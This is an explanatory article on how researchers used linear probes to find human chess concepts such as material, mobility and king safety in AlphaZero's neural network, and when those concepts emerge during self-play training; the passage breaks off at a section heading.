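# Human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network and when they emerge in training

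## AlphaZero's network and what its games had shown by 2020

AlphaZero is a program for playing board games that DeepMind, an artificial-intelligence company in London, presented in December 2017. Its developers gave it the rules of chess but no human games, opening theory or advice on how to judge a position. It learned by playing against itself, and within hours it overtook Stockfish 8, then one of the strongest chess engines. The program relies on an artificial neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers (its parameters) that training tunes. The network takes in a chess position and returns a forecast of the result and a probability for every possible move.

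Human players make the same judgements and justify them with concepts: White is a pawn ahead, Black's king is exposed, the knight has no good squares. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues asked whether anything corresponding to such concepts exists inside AlphaZero's network. The group was made up of researchers at DeepMind and Google and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. They published a revised version in the journal PNAS in 2022. Human concepts were directly readable in earlier engines but not in AlphaZero's network, which left the question open.

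### How hand-written engines judge a position

In 1997 the computer Deep Blue defeated the human world champion, and for the next two decades the best chess programs shared its basic design. They combined a very fast search through possible continuations with an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a single number saying who stands better and by how much. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the paper that introduced AlphaZero, describe how Stockfish does this. Programmers write a long list of features φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, each of which measures one aspect of the position. They give each feature a weight w, partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning, and the evaluation is the weighted sum

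v = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + …

Most of the features are standard chess ideas. Material is the total value of a side's pieces, with a knight or bishop usually counted as about three pawns, a rook as five and a queen as nine. Imbalance adjusts that total for particular combinations, such as two bishops against a bishop and a knight. Mobility measures how many squares the pieces attack. King safety measures how exposed a king is, based on nearby attackers and the pawns sheltering it. Other features cover pawn structure, threats and the space a side controls.

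In *Game Changer* (2019), their book on AlphaZero's chess, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan ran a sample position through an online guide to Stockfish's evaluation. The numbers below are in Stockfish's own units, each a small fraction of a pawn, and a positive difference favours White.

| Group of features | White, middlegame | Black, middlegame | Difference, middlegame | Difference, endgame |
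|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 8599 | 8651 | −52 | −306 |
| Imbalance | −11 | 0 | −11 | −11 |
| King | −49 | −128 | +79 | +18 |
| Mobility | 147 | 151 | −4 | +17 |
| Pawns | 20 | 48 | −28 | −36 |
| Threats | 114 | 117 | −3 | −8 |
| All other groups | −21 | −32 | +11 | +43 |
| Total | 8799 | 8807 | −8 | −283 |

Stockfish keeps separate weights for the middlegame and the endgame, and the example shows why. The position is almost level under the middlegame weights, because Black's exposed king makes up for White's small material deficit. White is clearly worse under the endgame weights, where the deficit outweighs Black's exposed king because endgames leave few pieces to attack a king.

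The formula is reliable only in quiet positions, where no capture or check is pending, so Stockfish first plays out any pending captures and checks and then evaluates the resulting position. It examines about 70 million positions per second this way. Every term in the formula has a name and a definition in code, which matters here because McGrath and colleagues later used many of those definitions, taken from Stockfish 8, as their list of human concepts.

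In chess notation, the letters a to h name the board's columns (files) and the numbers 1 to 8 its rows (ranks), counted from White's side. "1. e4" means that White's first move is a pawn to e4, and "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3" adds Black's reply, a pawn to e5, and White's second move, a knight to f3. K, Q, R, B and N stand for king, queen, rook, bishop and knight. An x marks a capture, and three dots before a move show that it is Black's, as in "31...c5". A ply is a single move by one side.

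### The network

AlphaZero's network receives the board as a stack of 119 planes, each an 8×8 grid with one number per square. Twelve planes mark where the pieces stand, one for each of the six piece types on each side, with a 1 on occupied squares and a 0 elsewhere. Two more record whether the position has occurred before. The stack holds these fourteen planes for the current position and for each of the seven before it, which makes 112. The last seven planes give the side to move, the four castling rights and two move counters. The encoding always shows the board from the viewpoint of the player to move. It does not include a list of features such as piece values or king safety.

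The input then passes through 20 residual blocks, which this account also calls layers. Each block applies two convolutions. A convolution computes, for every square, weighted sums over that square and its immediate neighbours, with the same weights everywhere on the board; AlphaZero's convolutions use 256 different sets of weights, so they produce 256 numbers per square. The block adds its result to what it received. In the notation of McGrath and colleagues, the output of layer l is

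zˡ = ReLU(zˡ⁻¹ + gˡ(zˡ⁻¹)),

where g stands for the two convolutions and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers that come out of a layer for a given position are its activations, and there are 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 of them per layer.

Because each block adds to its input, information can pass through the network largely unaltered, and neighbouring layers tend to resemble each other. A convolution reaches only one square in each direction, so the network needs several layers to relate distant pieces. An activation at a8 cannot depend on a rook at a1, seven squares away, before the seventh convolution, which is in the fourth layer. Silver, Hubert and colleagues acknowledged that such a network suits chess less naturally than Go, because chess has long-range pieces.

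After the twentieth layer, the network splits into two outputs. The value head produces a number v, the expected result of the game, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). The policy head produces a probability for each of 4,672 conceivable moves (73 ways of moving from each of the 64 squares). The program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest. The resulting distribution is called the prior because AlphaZero computes it before looking ahead.

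### Search, and why the later study leaves it out

In a game AlphaZero does not simply play the move with the highest prior. It runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds up a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each simulation starts at the current position and walks down the tree. At every position on the way it picks the move with the largest value of Q + U. Q is the average evaluation that earlier simulations found after that move, and U is an exploration bonus. AlphaZero inherited the bonus from DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, for which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), define it as

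U = c · P · √N / (1 + n).

P is the move's prior, n is the number of times the search has tried this move, N is the total for all moves from that position, and c is a constant. The search therefore tries moves with a high prior early, and a move's bonus shrinks the more often it is tried. When the search reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the search uses that value to update the averages along the path. After the last simulation, AlphaZero plays the move it has tried most often.

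AlphaZero's search can rank moves very differently from the prior. Sadler and Regan reproduce an example from one of its games against Stockfish, with the program's internal figures. The prior gave the bishop move 30.Bd3 a probability of 29.8 percent and the pawn advance 30.d5 only 10.2 percent. After searching 64 positions, AlphaZero rated the pawn advance higher, with an expected score for White of 0.87, compared with 0.60 for the bishop move.

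McGrath and colleagues study the network alone, without search. In the 2021 version of their paper, they explain that they wanted to capture the intuitive side of chess play, rather than the truth about a position that calculation can establish. The network alone is a much weaker player than the complete program, so the study's findings do not cover everything AlphaZero can do. The gap has been measured in Go, where the AlphaGo Zero network had an Elo rating of 3,055 on its own and 5,185 with search. A difference of 200 points already corresponds to winning three games in four. The network still reflects search to some extent, because training repeatedly pulls the prior towards the results of search.

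### The self-play loop

Training started from random parameters, so the first games were close to random. Matthew Lai, one of AlphaZero's developers, told Sadler and Regan that almost all of them were drawn under the fifty-move rule, which ends a game after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The first information about what winning positions look like came from the rare games in which one side checkmated the other by chance.

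From there two processes run side by side. In one, the current network plays games against itself, choosing each move by MCTS. Every position goes into storage with two labels: the proportion of visits that the search gave to each move, written π, and the final result of the game, written z. In the other process, the program draws positions from storage and adjusts the parameters θ so as to reduce the loss

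(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the game's result. The second penalises a prior p that differs from the outcome of the search. The third keeps the parameters from growing too large. A better network improves the search, which then supplies better targets for the network. The loss never refers to material, mobility or any other human concept.

McGrath and colleagues trained their own copies of AlphaZero. Each run lasted 1,000,000 training steps, and each step updated the parameters once using a batch of 4,096 positions. The storage held the most recent 1 million positions, with at most 30 from any one game, because successive positions in a game are similar. Self-play used 800 simulations per move. After every 1,000 steps, the program replaced the network that generates the games with a newer one and saved a copy to disk. Researchers can examine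 each of these copies, called checkpoints, as a separate network to find out when a concept appears.

The 2021 version states that the learning rate, which scales each update, started at 0.2 and was cut tenfold after each of 100,000, 300,000, 500,000 and 700,000 steps, so early updates were far larger than late ones. To vary the games, the program mixed random noise into the priors and, for the first thirty plies of a game, drew its moves at random in proportion to their visits. In 80 percent of games, a side resigned once its expected score fell to 5 percent, and the other 20 percent were played to the end.

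The original AlphaZero had trained for slightly less time, playing 44 million games over 700,000 steps in nine hours. According to Silver and colleagues, it passed Stockfish after about 300,000 steps, or four hours. In a 100-game match against Stockfish at one minute per move, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, roughly a thousandth as many as Stockfish. A run of a million steps therefore covers all of AlphaZero's progress from random moves to play well beyond human strength.

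### What observers inferred from the games

Before anyone probed the network for chess concepts, evidence about what such programs learn came from watching them play. The most detailed early record concerns Go. Silver and colleagues followed AlphaGo Zero through about three days of training and noted when familiar patterns appeared. After 3 hours it went greedily for captures, as human beginners do. At 10 hours the corner sequence it played most often was a weak one. By 19 hours its games showed the basics of life and death (whether a group of stones can escape capture), influence and territory. At 47 hours its most frequent corner sequence was one that professionals also use, though it later favoured a new variation. A game from hour 70 involved several simultaneous battles and ended in a win by half a point.

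AlphaGo Zero learned some Go concepts in a different order from human students. Ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, are among the first things a human student learns, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. In the same paper, Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate expert human moves. It predicted 54.3 percent of the moves in professional games, compared with 49.0 percent for the self-taught network, yet the self-taught program became the stronger player within 24 hours. Silver and colleagues took this as a sign that AlphaGo Zero may have been learning a strategy different in kind from human play. Still, AlphaGo Zero predicted the professional's move about half the time without ever having seen a human game, so it had clearly learned much of what human players know.

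This evidence varies in quality. The counts of corner sequences are objective, since a sequence either occurs on the board or does not, but the claim that a game shows an understanding of influence is an expert's interpretation of a few selected games.

The fullest account of AlphaZero's chess was Sadler and Regan's *Game Changer*. They went through more than two thousand unpublished games for it, according to The Week in Chess' *Game Changer (AlphaZero)*. They describe AlphaZero's play in the ordinary vocabulary of chess strategy. They found that it seeks secure posts for its pieces, pushes its rook's pawn towards the enemy king, and gives up material for long-term advantages. Above all, it makes its own pieces more active and restricts its opponent's. DeepMind's *AlphaZero: Shedding new light on chess, shogi, and Go* (2018) also lists king safety and pawn structure among the human motifs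 that emerged in self-play, along with familiar openings.

One of the games in the book shows what Sadler means by restriction. AlphaZero, playing Black against Stockfish, had a far-advanced pawn on a3, which Sadler counted among Black's strongest assets. AlphaZero gave it up in the sequence 31...c5 32.Nc2 g5 33.Nxa3 g4 34.Kg1 g3. The white knight had to go to the edge of the board to capture it, and Black's advancing pawns shut White's king into the corner. Later in the game, Stockfish had a useless knight and a rook tied to its back rank, while Black had an unstoppable c-pawn. Sadler had expected a more conventional plan.

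A game in which AlphaZero appears to value mobility above material does not establish that its network computes anything like mobility. The network might instead respond to thousands of narrower patterns that happen to favour active pieces. The preference could also come largely from the search, which may have looked ahead and found that the restricted side loses. Sadler and Regan trace part of AlphaZero's style to search. Stockfish evaluates a position by the single best line it has found, whereas AlphaZero averages over all the lines it has examined, and they believe that this averaging steers it towards positions that are promising in general.

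AlphaZero's developers could not settle the matter either. Game Changer calls the workings of the value network "a bit of a mystery". Lai observed that hand-written engines apply terms like mobility almost indiscriminately and must therefore give them low weights, whereas a neural network could in principle learn to apply them only where they matter. David Silver, who led the research on AlphaZero, said the network could learn a feature such as an open file with doubled pawns, but could equally learn complex features that work well for the machine and that a human would struggle to interpret. Both men were describing what this type of network could learn, and nobody had yet examined AlphaZero's network to find out which features it used.

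### Why self-play makes for a stronger test

Researchers had already found human concepts in other neural networks. McGrath and colleagues cite image classifiers in which single neurons respond to mountain tops or to snow, and language models whose activations carry information about grammar. They note that such findings might not generalise, because all of these networks learned from material that humans had produced, and the classifiers were trained to sort pictures under labels that people had chosen. A network that learns to reproduce human distinctions may well contain human concepts, so finding them there is little evidence of what a network would develop on its own. The 2021 version adds that none of these networks exceeded human performance, and that they may have been easy to interpret because they were comparatively simple.

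Neither objection applies to AlphaZero. It had no human games to imitate, and with search it plays far better than any human. If its network encodes material or king safety in a recognisable form, imitation cannot be the reason. A negative result would also have been informative. McGrath and colleagues argue that if the network's activations bore no relation to human concepts, explanations of its decisions in human terms could at best be rationalisations after the fact, and further study would be unlikely to be fruitful.

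The test is imperfect, however. AlphaZero's designers matched the network to the grid of the chessboard and gave each type of piece its own input plane, so some human distinctions were there from the start. More importantly, AlphaZero and human players learned the same game. The rules make a queen more powerful than a knight and end the game at checkmate, and any strong player has to take account of both facts somehow. Finding human concepts in the network would therefore show that a learner can arrive at them from chess itself, without human teaching, but not that networks trained on other tasks, with less sharply defined rules and goals, must arrive at human concepts too.

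## How linear probes search the network for human concepts

Each layer of AlphaZero's network produces 16,384 numbers for a position, and none of them is labeled as mobility or king safety. To search for such concepts, McGrath and colleagues used linear probes, which try to predict a concept's value using only a weighted sum of a single layer's activations. They chose concepts that a computer program can calculate for any position. If a probe predicts well on positions that weren't used to choose its weights, the concept is decodable from that layer. Repeating the test for every layer, and for checkpoints throughout training, shows where and when each concept becomes decodable.

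### Origins of the method

The idea comes from research on image classifiers, networks that assign a label such as "lion" to a picture. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate linear classifier on the output of each layer, all to predict the same labels. They compared these probes to thermometers placed at different locations, because a probe measures the network without changing it. One network they probed was ResNet-50, which is built from residual blocks, as AlphaZero's network is. A probe on the raw pixels chose the wrong label for 99 percent of the pictures held back for checking. The error fell at almost every block, from 94 percent after the first to 31 percent after the sixteenth and last.

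Alain and Bengio noted that a probe can predict properties other than the labels the network was trained on. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) builds a method on this idea. Suppose a user wants to know whether a network relies on stripes to recognise zebras, although "striped" is not one of its labels. The user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups by their activations in one layer. The direction from the random group to the striped group is called the concept activation vector. The user then calculates whether shifting the activations slightly in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra".

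Kim and colleagues also compared how well the linear classifiers performed in different layers. Colours were easy to separate throughout the network, while objects and people became easier to separate in the higher layers. McGrath's group, which included Been Kim, reused the linear fit and the comparison between layers but left out the test with shifted activations. They also didn't have to collect examples by hand, because programmers had already written many chess concepts as code.

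Researchers still use the technique. *LPASS* (2025), a paper on detecting software vulnerabilities, describes the usual setup for language models, in which a probe after each layer predicts a simple property of the input, such as the number of lines in a piece of code.

### What counts as a concept

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. In symbols, a concept c takes the network's input z⁰ and returns a value c(z⁰). Their simplest example is the bishop pair:

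c(z⁰) = 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise.

Some concepts, like this one, have a yes/no answer. Others take whole numbers, such as the difference in the number of pawns, or values on a continuous scale, such as Stockfish's overall evaluation. In every case, someone has written the rule in advance, without using the network. Any rule whose result a program can compute counts as a concept, from crude features that beginners check for to judgements that took engine programmers years to tune.

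The study used 93 concepts from Stockfish 8. The engine reports its evaluation in thirteen groups: material, imbalance, pawns, knights, bishops, rooks, queens, mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns, space and the total. A group can have values for each side and for the difference between them, each in a middlegame, an endgame and a "phased" version. The phased version averages the middlegame and endgame values, weighted by how far the game has progressed. In the sample position tabulated earlier, the difference in threats was −3 under the middlegame weights and −8 under the endgame weights. If Stockfish counted that position as three-quarters middlegame, the phased value would be 0.75 × (−3) + 0.25 × (−8) = −4.25. The study concentrated on the phased differences between the sides because these are the values that Stockfish adds up. Like AlphaZero's input, the concepts take the viewpoint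 of the player to move, with "mine" and "opponent's" in place of White and Black.

McGrath and colleagues chose Stockfish 8, although newer versions existed, because Sadler and Regan had compared AlphaZero with it in detail. Using the same engine let the group check those observations against the network. It also ties the results to one engine's definitions, and the group acknowledges that other engines, other versions of Stockfish and individual grandmasters would judge some positions differently.

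The researchers wrote another 116 concepts themselves. Most of these describe specific patterns on the board, and about a third concern pawns. The table gives examples from both lists. Here, a pinned piece is one that shields its own king from attack, and an open file is a file without pawns.

| Concept | Source | Type of value | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | Stockfish 8 | continuous | Scores threats to pieces, such as undefended pieces or a pawn that can safely advance to attack a stronger piece |
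| Space | Stockfish 8 | continuous | Depends on the safe squares for knights and bishops on the four central files, ranks 2 to 4 |
| Simple material | custom | whole number | Pawns + 3 × knights + 3 × bishops + 5 × rooks + 9 × queens |
| Isolated pawns | custom | whole number | Number of pawns with no friendly pawn on a neighbouring file |
| Knight fork | custom | yes/no | An unpinned knight attacks two pieces of higher value |
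| Contested open file | custom | yes/no | Rooks or queens of both colours stand on the same open file |
| Mate threat | custom | yes/no | The opponent could give checkmate at once if the player to move passed |

The two lists overlap. Material, for instance, appears both as the simple count in the table and as Stockfish's score, which changes with the phase of the game. Comparing the results for two such versions can show whether a result depends on the general idea or on the details of Stockfish's formula.

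One set of custom concepts does not quite fit the definition. These concepts record, for each of eight squares, whether a piece was captured there on the next move of the human game from which the position came. That depends on which move the player chose, so it cannot be predicted perfectly from the position alone.

### The positions

McGrath and colleagues randomly selected 100,000 human games from the archive of ChessBase, which publishes a large database of recorded games. They calculated the concepts and AlphaZero's activations for every position in these games and removed duplicate positions. They then randomly drew three separate sets from the remaining positions: a training set for fitting the probes, a validation set for choosing a setting of the fitting procedure, and a test set for the final score. For concepts with many possible values, the training set held 100,000 positions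 and the other two held 30,000 each.

For yes/no concepts, the group also balanced the sets so that half of the positions had the feature and half did not. If a player were in check in only 5 percent of positions, a probe that always answered "no" would be right 95 percent of the time without having learned anything. In a balanced set, it would be right exactly half the time. Balancing limits the amount of data because some features are rare. The smallest training set for a yes/no concept had 50,363 positions.

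Every checkpoint is tested on the same positions from human games, so only the network changes between tests. AlphaZero's own games change greatly during training, and if each checkpoint had been tested on games from its own stage, a rise in a probe's accuracy could have come from the changing positions. However, the results describe how the network processes positions that humans reach, which may differ from those that arose in self-play.

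The random draw picks individual positions rather than whole games, so two positions from one game can land in different sets. This matters little for concepts with many values, because 160,000 positions from 100,000 games average 1.6 per game, so near-identical positions from the same game should be uncommon. The sets may be less well separated for rare yes/no concepts that persist for many moves, such as a particular pawn formation, because the positions with the feature come from fewer games.

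### Fitting a probe

For a concept with many values, the probe is an ordinary linear regression. It multiplies each activation zᵢ of a layer by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results and adds a constant b:

g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₆₃₈₄z₁₆₃₈₄ + b

Suppose a layer had only three activations, with the values 2, 0 and 5 for some position. If the probe's weights were 0.5, −1 and 0.2 and its constant were −1, it would predict 1 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 1.

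For a yes/no concept, the probe passes the same sum through the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. A sum of 1 becomes 0.73, which counts as a "yes" because it is above 0.5.

To find the weights, a program minimises a loss over the N positions of the training set:

(1/N) · Σₙ (g(zₙ) − c(zₙ⁰))² + λ · Σᵢ |wᵢ|

Here zₙ stands for the layer's activations in position n, and c(zₙ⁰) for the true value of the concept in that position. The first part is the average squared error of the predictions. The second part, an L1 penalty, increases with the size of the probe's weights, and λ sets its strength. The network's parameters stay fixed while the probe is trained. Each combination of concept, layer and checkpoint has its own set of probe weights. With 209 concepts, 20 layers and the raw input, a single checkpoint requires 4,389 probes, so the procedure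 has to be automatic.

The penalty is necessary because a layer has so many activations. With 16,384 weights and 100,000 positions, a probe has only about six positions for each weight, so it can fit coincidences in the training data. If the target were pure noise, an ordinary regression without a penalty would still account for about 16 percent of the variation in the target on the training positions (16,384 divided by 100,000), and for none of it on new ones. Alain and Bengio had warned of the same danger in a network whose early layers had a few million activations, and they suggested using a random subset of the activations or averaging over regions of the image.

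The L1 penalty deals with the problem by setting most weights to exactly zero. The penalty grows at a constant rate λ as a weight moves away from zero, so the weight stays at zero unless moving it reduces the squared error faster than that. An activation that helps only through a few coincidences in the training set does not reduce the error fast enough, so its weight stays at zero. The resulting probes are sparse, meaning they use only a small part of the layer. McGrath and colleagues tried λ = 0.003, 0.006 and 0.01 for concepts with many values, and 0.01 and 0.1 for yes/no concepts, and in each case kept the λ that worked best on the validation set.

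A more powerful probe would often predict better, but its success would be harder to interpret. Every concept on the list can be computed from the position, and a large enough neural network could learn to do so from the board alone. If the probe were such a network, a good prediction might reflect what the probe had learned rather than what AlphaZero had learned. A weighted sum can do very little computation, so if it predicts a concept well, the layers before it must already have done most of the computation. However, a weighted sum can score poorly on a concept that a layer encodes in a complicated way or spreads over many activations.

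### How the study scores a probe

The study uses one score for concepts with many values and another for yes/no concepts, and calculates both on the test set. The score for many-valued concepts is the coefficient of determination:

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

Suppose a concept has the true values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 in five positions, and a probe predicts −1.5, −1, 0, 1 and 1.5. The mean of the true values is 0, so their squared deviations add up to 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10. The probe is wrong by 0.5 in two positions, so its squared errors add up to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Its score is 1 − 0.5/10 = 0.95. A perfect probe would score 1, and a probe that predicted 0 every time would score 0. A probe whose predictions were worse than the mean would have a negative score.

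The same errors lower r² more when a concept varies less. If the true values were −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the probe were again wrong by 0.5 at each end, r² would drop to 1 − 0.5/2.5 = 0.80. A high r² therefore means that a probe separates high values from low ones across the range that occurs in human games, not that its errors are small in absolute terms.

For yes/no concepts, the score rescales accuracy so that guessing earns nothing:

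s = 2 × accuracy − 1

A probe that classifies 85 percent of the balanced test positions correctly scores 2 × 0.85 − 1 = 0.70. The score is 0 at 50 percent accuracy and 1 at 100 percent.

McGrath and colleagues introduced this scaling so that readers could compare the two kinds of concept. The comparison is accurate at the ends of the scale but only approximate in between. With answers coded as 1 and 0, the probe that is right 85 percent of the time would have an r² of 1 − 0.15/0.25 = 0.40, well below its score of 0.70. A yes/no concept with a score of 0.70 and a continuous concept with an r² of 0.70 are therefore not equally well predicted.

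### Three baselines

A probe can score highly for reasons unrelated to what AlphaZero learned, so McGrath and colleagues compare each result with three baselines.

One linear probe is trained on the raw input, called layer 0, where some concepts are already available. The number of pawns a player has is the sum of the 64 numbers on the plane that marks those pawns, so a weighted sum can calculate it without the network. Counting bishops in the same way nearly detects the bishop pair, since a player with two bishops almost always has one on each colour. But the probe cannot represent whether a rook can capture the opponent's queen, because in a weighted sum of the input, a rook on a1 contributes the same amount wherever the queen stands and whatever stands between them. If the score for such a concept rises from one layer to the next, the network has done some of the necessary computation.

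Another baseline is the network at training step 0, when its parameters are still random, because only the improvement over this untrained network is evidence of learning. Random layers can also help a probe, since they turn the 7,616 numbers of the input into 16,384 activations that mix neighbouring squares in many ways, and some of these mixtures may happen to be useful. Alain and Bengio had measured such an effect in a small network for recognising handwritten digits. Before any training, a probe on its input misread about 8 percent of the digits, while probes on the later layers misread about 2 percent.

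The remaining baseline replaces the concept with random numbers, drawn independently for each position from a normal distribution. Kim and colleagues had found that a linear classifier will always produce some direction, even for a meaningless set of pictures, so they required a concept's effect to be consistent over many repetitions of the fit, typically 500. In the chess study, the probes for random numbers scored zero at every layer and checkpoint. This was expected, because the numbers are unrelated to the positions and no method could predict them for new ones. The result shows that the test set was properly separate from the training set and that the penalty and scoring worked as intended. It does not show how well a probe would predict an arbitrary rule that depends on the position but has no meaning for chess players.

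### Reading a what-when-where plot

For each concept, the scores form a grid, with layers along one axis and training steps along the other. McGrath and colleagues call a chart of this grid a what-when-where plot (what concept, when in training, where in the network). The following table shows a small part of such a grid, with numbers invented for illustration.

| Training step | Layer 0 (raw input) | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 20 |
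|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 32,000 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The column for layer 0 is the same in every row because training does not alter the input. The row for step 0 shows scores for the untrained network. The plot includes both baselines, so a reader can see how far the other scores rise above them.

Each column shows when a concept emerges during training. At layer 10, the score rises from 0.15 in the untrained network to 0.35 after 32,000 steps and 0.80 at the end. Each row shows where in the network the computation happens. In the final network, the score rises up to layer 10, so the first ten layers must make the concept easier to predict. The score then falls to 0.50 by layer 20, so the later layers have either discarded part of the information or hold it in a form that a weighted sum cannot use.

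If a concept's score is high everywhere, including at layer 0 and step 0, the input already makes the concept obvious. A score that stays near zero means that these probes cannot find the concept at any stage. McGrath and colleagues note that there is no particular score above which a concept counts as present, and they put more weight on changes, especially sharp rises, than on the level of a single score. Because the positions and the fitting procedure are the same for every cell of the grid, a difference between two cells in the same plot must come from the activations. The group also produced a complete set of plots for a second training run with a different seed, to check that the patterns were not specific to one run.

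### How a layer can add to what a probe finds

Scores that rise with depth seem to contradict a basic result of information theory. Every layer calculates its activations from the layer before, and the first layer calculates them from the input, so no layer can contain any information about the position that the input lacks. The formal statement is the data processing inequality. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

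I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If X is the value of a chess concept, Y the input and Z the activations of some layer, the layer can at best preserve what the input contains, and it may lose some of it. Yet a probe on layer 10 may predict the concept well where a probe on the input fails.

Mutual information doesn't measure how much work it takes to extract an answer. Alain and Bengio illustrated this with a photograph of a lion next to a printout of the picture file in hexadecimal code. The printout contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would warn a person in time to escape.

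A linear probe can fail to predict a concept even from inputs that fully determine it. Suppose each side has exactly one bishop, and the concept is whether the two bishops stand on squares of opposite colours, which matters a great deal in endgames. Let a be 1 if the player's bishop is on a light square and 0 if it is on a dark one, and let b be the same for the opponent's bishop. The concept is true when a and b differ. If all four combinations are equally common, the concept is true half the time for either value of a, and likewise for b. No weighted sum of a and b then predicts it better than the constant ½, so r² is 0.

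A layer can calculate ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If the bishops are on the same colour, both results are 0. If they are on opposite colours, one result is 1 and the other is 0. The sum of the two results equals the concept's value, so a probe with both weights equal to 1 reaches an r² of 1. The layer has carried out a step that a weighted sum cannot, without adding any information about the position.

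Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this idea into a general measure. Their main example is an encrypted message. In principle it contains everything that the plain text contains, since unlimited computation could decipher it, but to someone with limited means it is worth almost nothing until it has been decrypted. They therefore measure information relative to a set V of predictors that an observer can use. Let H(Y) be the smallest average surprise that any predictor in V can achieve when it has to predict Y without further evidence, and H(Y|X) the smallest it can achieve when it also knows X. The surprise at an outcome is the negative logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the predictor gave it. The predictive V-information from X to Y is the difference:

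I_V(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, the data processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information.

The measure has a direct link to the scores in the chess study. Suppose V contains only predictors that calculate a weighted sum of X and treat Y as normally distributed around the result, with a fixed variance of ½. The surprise at a value y is then the squared error plus a constant. Without evidence, the best such predictor names the mean of Y, and its average squared error is the variance of Y. With evidence, the average squared error is that of the best linear regression. The constants cancel, which leaves

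I_V(X → Y) = variance of Y − mean squared error = r² × variance of Y.

In the earlier example with five positions, the variance was 10/5 = 2 and the mean squared error was 0.5/5 = 0.1. The V-information is the difference, 1.9, which equals r² times the variance, or 0.95 × 2. A concept's variance over the test positions is the same for every layer and checkpoint, so within one plot, the information available to a linear probe rises in proportion to r². McGrath and colleagues interpret their plots this way.

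The correspondence is exact only for the best possible linear predictor. The study trains its probes with a penalty and on a limited number of positions, so their scores may understate how much information a linear predictor could extract. The accuracy score for yes/no concepts is based on the same idea but has no equally simple formula.

The choice of V also affects how to interpret a low score. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, point out that a network can encode a quantity in a strongly nonlinear way, so that the total information is high but the linearly usable part is low. They also show that two sets of activations can look different to a restricted observer and equivalent to a more capable one. If a concept's score falls between layer 10 and layer 20, the information may still be there in another form. A more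 powerful probe could help settle a particular case, but a probe with unlimited power could recover from the raw input every concept that is a function of the position, and its scores would no longer distinguish one layer from another.

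## Which concepts can be decoded, at which layer and at which training step

Stockfish's total score is the broadest concept on the list, since it adds up material, mobility, king safety and all the other features. At the beginning of training, probes could hardly predict it from any layer of AlphaZero's network. McGrath and colleagues found that accuracy began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps. From 64,000 steps onwards, r² was above 0.75 after ten layers, and from 128,000 steps it stayed roughly level. An r² of 0.75 means a probe's typical error is half the concept's standard deviation, which would be one pawn if total scores in human games had a standard deviation of two pawns.

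Many other concepts follow a similar pattern. McGrath and colleagues report that probes do poorly on the raw input and on the untrained network, and in many cases at every layer until about 32,000 training steps. After that, accuracy rises quickly with depth over the early layers and then levels off, typically past layer 10.

The first 32,000 steps are only about 3 percent of the run, but by then training had sampled about 131 million stored positions, counting repeats (32,000 × 4,096). The learning rate stayed at 0.2 for the first 100,000 steps, so the sudden rise cannot come from a change in the training schedule. The levelling-off near 128,000 steps is harder to interpret because it comes soon after the first tenfold cut in the learning rate, and smaller updates would slow any kind of learning.

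McGrath and colleagues take the plateau after layer 10 as a sign that the network has finished computing these concepts by then. They suggest that the remaining layers either select moves or compute features not on their list. Because each block adds to its input, a concept available at layer 10 can remain available at layer 20 without further computation, so the plateau is not evidence that the later layers use the concept.

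For both mobility and king safety, r² rises sharply at about 32,000 training steps. Around the same step, these concepts gain weight in the network's evaluation, and its choice of openings begins to change quickly. Stockfish's measure of mobility is much easier to predict from the trained network, which fills part of the gap left by *Game Changer*. This does not establish how much of AlphaZero's preference for active pieces comes from the network and how much from the search.

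The following table lists the main results, including several exceptions to the common pattern.

| Concept | Where and when probes can predict it |
|---|---|
| Total score (Stockfish) | r² above 0.75 after layer 10 from 64,000 steps; roughly level from 128,000 steps |
| Mobility, king safety (Stockfish) | Sharp rise at about 32,000 steps |
| Check; possible capture of the opponent's queen | Accuracy builds up over the early layers |
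| Mate threat | Accuracy increases through the whole network |
| Threats (Stockfish) | Sharp rise at about 32,000 steps; in the trained network, a fairly low peak in an early layer, then a fall |
| Imbalance (Stockfish) | Peak in an early layer; after 100,000 steps, a fall in the later layers |
| Piece count of one side | Easy at every layer and step, including the raw input |
| Simple material difference | Only after training; accuracy increases with depth |
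| Pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop | Low accuracy even at its peak |

### Captures, checks and mate threats

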